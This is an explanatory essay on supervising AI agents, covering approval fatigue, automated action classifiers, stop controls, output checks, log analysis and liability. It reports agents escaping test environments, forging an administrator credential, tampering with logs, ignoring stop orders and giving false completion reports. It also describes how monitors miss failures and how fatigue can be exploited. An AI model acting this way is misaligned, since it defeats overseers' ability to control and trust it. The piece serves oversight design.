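Habit weakens the check because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests expects the next one to be harmless too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also cite an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is to take over when it fails. An employee who learned which restaurants share a name by updating the firm's customer list by hand might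 lose track of them after a year of just clicking "approve".

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose with experience.

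Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the software sent her all 125 actions in a test set, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when it sent her only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions. An attacker could exploit her fatigue by placing one malicious action after 50 harmless ones. If the software forwards 44 of the harmless ones, she misses the malicious one about 40 per cent of the time.

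Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and the result follows from that assumption. Anthropic's testers also got worse over time, but they started at 17 per cent, far from the simulated reviewer's perfect start. The simulation is a good reason to count approvals, but it can't be used to estimate how many a person can handle.

### Approval by consequence

The owner can save her attention for the requests that matter by holding for her review only actions that she can't undo, that reach someone outside the firm, or that are unusually large. A corrected telephone number goes straight through, because the database keeps the old one. Deleting a customer, emailing a restaurant that has never dealt with the firm, or making a sixteenth change of address in one night has to wait until morning. If six actions are waiting and she spends two minutes on each, she needs 12 minutes instead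 of 33 and has time to phone a restaurant.

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. It lets the agent read files, search text and make edits inside the project folder, where version control can reverse them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model that decides whether to block them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual review when the work affects other teams.

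The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work.

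The check did less well on harder cases. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, an earlier version missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The owner's request to "clean up the customer list" could cause the same mistake. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

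Someone also has to decide which actions count as serious, and the answer isn't obvious. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three kinds of reviewer. It rated 87 safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. An owner should therefore write the categories down, with examples.

Small actions can also add up to serious harm even if none of them reaches the threshold. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at Starkey Hearing, described to TechTarget an agent that tries to repair a failing service by restarting it, adding capacity, redirecting traffic and undoing a software release. Each step looks reasonable, but together they may disrupt other systems. The software should therefore count changes over the whole run, as the firm's limit on address changes does.

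### Monitoring during a run

A person watching a run sees tool calls, results, costs and alerts, usually after the agent has acted. How long she has to respond depends on how fast the damage grows. PocketOS's data was deleted in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. The conversation between Ash and Flux ran for nine days, and a person could easily have noticed it.

At the firm, an alert at 2:40 a.m. is of little use if the owner reads it at 8, so the software should pause the agent before notifying her. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told TechTarget that firms could raise an alert whenever an agent uses a tool or web domain outside an approved list. Ordinary access logs show which account entered a system and when, but may not show what prompted the agent or whether its task required the access.

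In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and the UK's AISI allowed internet access on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

His judgement is broadly right, but both AISI and OpenAI did have signals. AISI had no monitoring designed for its test, but it declared an incident after its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates that OpenAI's signals came well before the break-in. The first escape attempts began as early as 9 July and the breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's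 loss of control*, but OpenAI's staff connected the breach to their own models only on the weekend of 18 July. Collecting signals helps only if somebody has the job of acting on them.

A second language model can read more of these signals than a person can, but it misses most failures of some kinds. In tests by Dubey, a model judge detected about 55 per cent of failures and raised false alarms on about 5 per cent of healthy cases. It caught every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18 per cent of those working from corrupted information. Dubey's statistical detector, described earlier, caught all the corrupted cases in the same runs, so an owner would do better to use both.

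### Stopping a run

A "stop" message typed into a chat is just more text for the model to read. If the agent is in the middle of a long tool call, the model may not read the message until the call ends, and may then decide to finish the job first. A script the agent has already started doesn't read the chat. A lead agent may receive the message without passing it to its subagents. Summer Yue's orders to stop had no effect while her agent was deleting her email, so she had to end its processes on the Mac Mini that ran it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*.

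A real stop control works outside the model, but each one leaves something running.

| Control | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the agent's process | The loop, and so any new tool call from it | Background scripts, subagents in other processes, requests already sent |
| Revoking credentials | New requests that need them | The loop itself, work on local files, sessions that are already open, access through other credentials |
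| Cancelling scheduled jobs | Future runs | The present run, and jobs on other machines |
| Holding outgoing mail | Messages still in the queue | Database changes, and messages sent through other services |
| Shutting down the machine | Everything that runs on it | Rented servers, subagents elsewhere, jobs that restart the machine |

The best first step depends on the harm. If the email agent is sending customers a false safety warning, the owner should hold the outgoing mail before she looks for the process. She then has to use the other controls, or the scheduled job will start the agents again at 2 a.m.

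Revoking a credential also fails if an agent can make a new one. Axios reports that during OpenAI's tests, a model found material from a signing key, which a system uses to mark credentials as genuine. Earlier agents had left the material behind, and the model used it to create a new administrator credential. The owner has to replace signing keys as well as passwords and tokens, and search for any accounts the agents created.

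Venkata argues that an agent should never control the mechanism that monitors and stops it. The firm could put its stop switch on a separate machine, with a credential that none of the agents can read, and let two staff members use it. They should test the switch on an ordinary night, then check the process list, mail queue and database for anything still active.

The switch can also be automatic. Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and asks a person what to do. If there is no one to ask, it ends the process. That rule would suit the firm's agents, which work while everyone is asleep.

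None of these controls works on another company's agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can act alone only where it governs every agent involved. If the firm's email agent has placed an order with a supplier's agent, stopping the email agent won't cancel the delivery, so somebody has to call the supplier.

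### Checking completed work

An agent's final message is poor evidence that it has done the work, as Ash's report about the secret email showed. Shapira and colleagues warn that such a report creates a false record of the system, and that people and other programs may base their next decisions on it.

At 4 a.m., the firm can run an ordinary program that checks the agents' work without relying on their reports. It counts the rows changed in the database, the messages that left the mail server, and any scheduled jobs or processes that remain. If the lead agent reports 12 corrected addresses and 12 emails, but the program finds 11 changed rows and 13 messages, the owner can look for the missing correction and the extra email.

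Dubey tested a similar idea on tasks that ended in a calculated total. A program recomputed each total from the tool results the agent had received, and caught 60 per cent of failed runs. When it also checked that the agent had made every required call, it caught 96 per cent. It raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The agents ran on small models, and most office work doesn't end in a number a program can recompute, so the rates may not hold for other agents and tasks.

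This kind of check also accepts whatever the tools returned, so it would pass an address the agent copied correctly from an out-of-date directory. The owner could phone two of the 12 restaurants to catch this kind of error.

### Reconstructing events from logs

After an incident, the supervisor works out what happened from the logs. She has days or weeks to review them instead of seconds, unless the system deletes them sooner. She can still fail because records are missing, because there are too many to read, or because she misinterprets them.

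All three difficulties affected the investigation of OpenAI's agents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, led the analysis of the transcripts and described it in a post on X in August 2026. The investigators needed AI to read the transcripts because there were more than a thousand, all extremely long, from agents that had run for several days. The AI's analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details, although the models doing it were about as capable as those under investigation. A single analysis agent could fit only a tiny fraction of the material into its context.

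The investigators checked the most important claims by hand, and told the AI to set out its evidence clearly enough for them to do so. Their understanding of events still changed greatly during their third and last visit to OpenAI, when they received much more complete data, so missing records were part of the problem as well as poor analysis. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs and gave the investigators only six days on site. The agents had also tried to tamper with logs.

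ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI plans to put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. Kahn takes Greenblatt's experience as a sign that this may not work well, and prefers access controls and network monitoring. But explaining what a thousand agents did over several days is much harder than flagging one suspicious step, so a monitor that is bad at the first task may still be useful for the second. Greenblatt thinks the investigators got the overall story, but expects the next such investigation to be harder, partly because future models may not reason in words that people can read.

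The same work is manageable for the kitchen-equipment firm. A person can read 200 actions in a morning if the log records each request, tool call and result, along with the credential the agent used. If she asks an AI for help, she should have it cite the log entries behind each claim, and she should read those entries herself.

### How many agents people can supervise

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) that no person or team could keep track of a large group of them. He puts the limit at "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and wants large swarms outlawed.

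The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's tests support Davenport's concern, but he gives no measurement to justify the figure of ten, and the number of agents is a poor guide to how much work it takes to supervise them. The firm's eight agents take 200 actions a night, while the single accounting agent with the damaged ledger record made 15,000 calls in under an hour. A ban on large groups would stop fifty subagents that can only read public web pages, but allow nine that share an administrator's password. It would also have prevented useful work. Davenport reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, although the company couldn't rule out that the agents had drawn on a human researcher's private data.

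The alternative is to have software monitor most of the agents' activity. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) expects companies to run thousands of agents and warns that human approval isn't always the right safeguard. Sherrets thinks firms may need agents to monitor other agents. But Davenport says that Google DeepMind researchers, who also count on this approach, admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do it.

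People can test such monitors by sampling. Suppose a company has 1,000 runs a day, and its staff read every run the monitor flags and 20 random runs that it doesn't. If the monitor overlooks a fault that affects 5 per cent of the unflagged runs, the chance that the day's sample contains at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The staff would probably discover the gap within two or three days. Rare faults take far longer to find by sampling, as they did for the owner who inspected ten random actions a night, so a rare deletion needs a hard limit or an approval step. Sampling can also miss agents that cooperate, because each run may look harmless on its own.

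Davenport is right that a company should not start more agents than it can supervise. But the limit on the number of agents should depend on what they can change, how fast they act, and how well the company's monitors have done in tests. For example, a company could run many research subagents at once while letting only one agent write to its database.

### Who is responsible

Each agent needs a named owner, because an agent can't compensate a customer or repair what it has broken. Naynesh Patel of the consultancy Accenture told TechTarget that a business should be able to say who owns an agent, what it may do, what evidence there is of what it did, and who can stop it. At the kitchen-equipment firm, the business owner could take this role and name a deputy for her holidays, and both would need access to the stop switch.

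Naming a responsible person in advance doesn't settle who is to blame afterwards. When Ash destroyed its own email setup to protect a stranger's secret, the stranger had asked for it, the owner had not restricted the agent's access, OpenClaw's developers had built the software, and another company had trained the model. Shapira and colleagues ask which of them was at fault but don't give an answer. They add that blame is even harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

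The named owner should also report incidents. An internal report can briefly state what the agents did, when, whom it affected, and what has been repaired. Public records help other firms, but they can appear late. The AI Incident Database created its entry for Yue's inbox, *Incident 1542* (2026), on 18 June, though it dates the incident to 23 February. Kahn argues for a regulator that could investigate and compel companies to hand over evidence, since OpenAI decided how much of its own incident the outside investigators could examine.

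Outsiders may not learn of an incident unless the agent's owner tells them. In two of three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models had entered companies' systems without the companies noticing. Hugging Face did notice its breach. It had published an account and called in the FBI before it and OpenAI made contact around 20 July, a week after the breach ended. If the firm's email agent wrongly tells 60 restaurants to stop using their ovens, the owner should contact them the same day, even if she doesn't yet know why it happened.

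The law is clearer about the duty to supervise agents than about who is liable for the harm they cause. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the overseer must be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. They note that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do this for every decision. An agent that updates a list of restaurants would probably not count as high-risk, so this requirement would not apply to it.

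In an early decision on liability, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, the kitchen-equipment firm could be liable if its email agent misinformed a customer. But the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this chatbot only answered questions. The ruling doesn't settle who is liable when an agent damages the property of someone who never dealt with its owner, or how the owner and the model's developer should share the cost.

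Martin told Scientific American that clearer civil liability might help with failures in testing, but he is wary of new laws after every incident. He thinks the larger question is who is responsible for agents that businesses release into general use. People build the agents and give them their tasks, he argues, "and so people have to take responsibility for that". A contract can settle whether the firm or its software supplier bears a loss, but it doesn't bind an injured person who never signed it.
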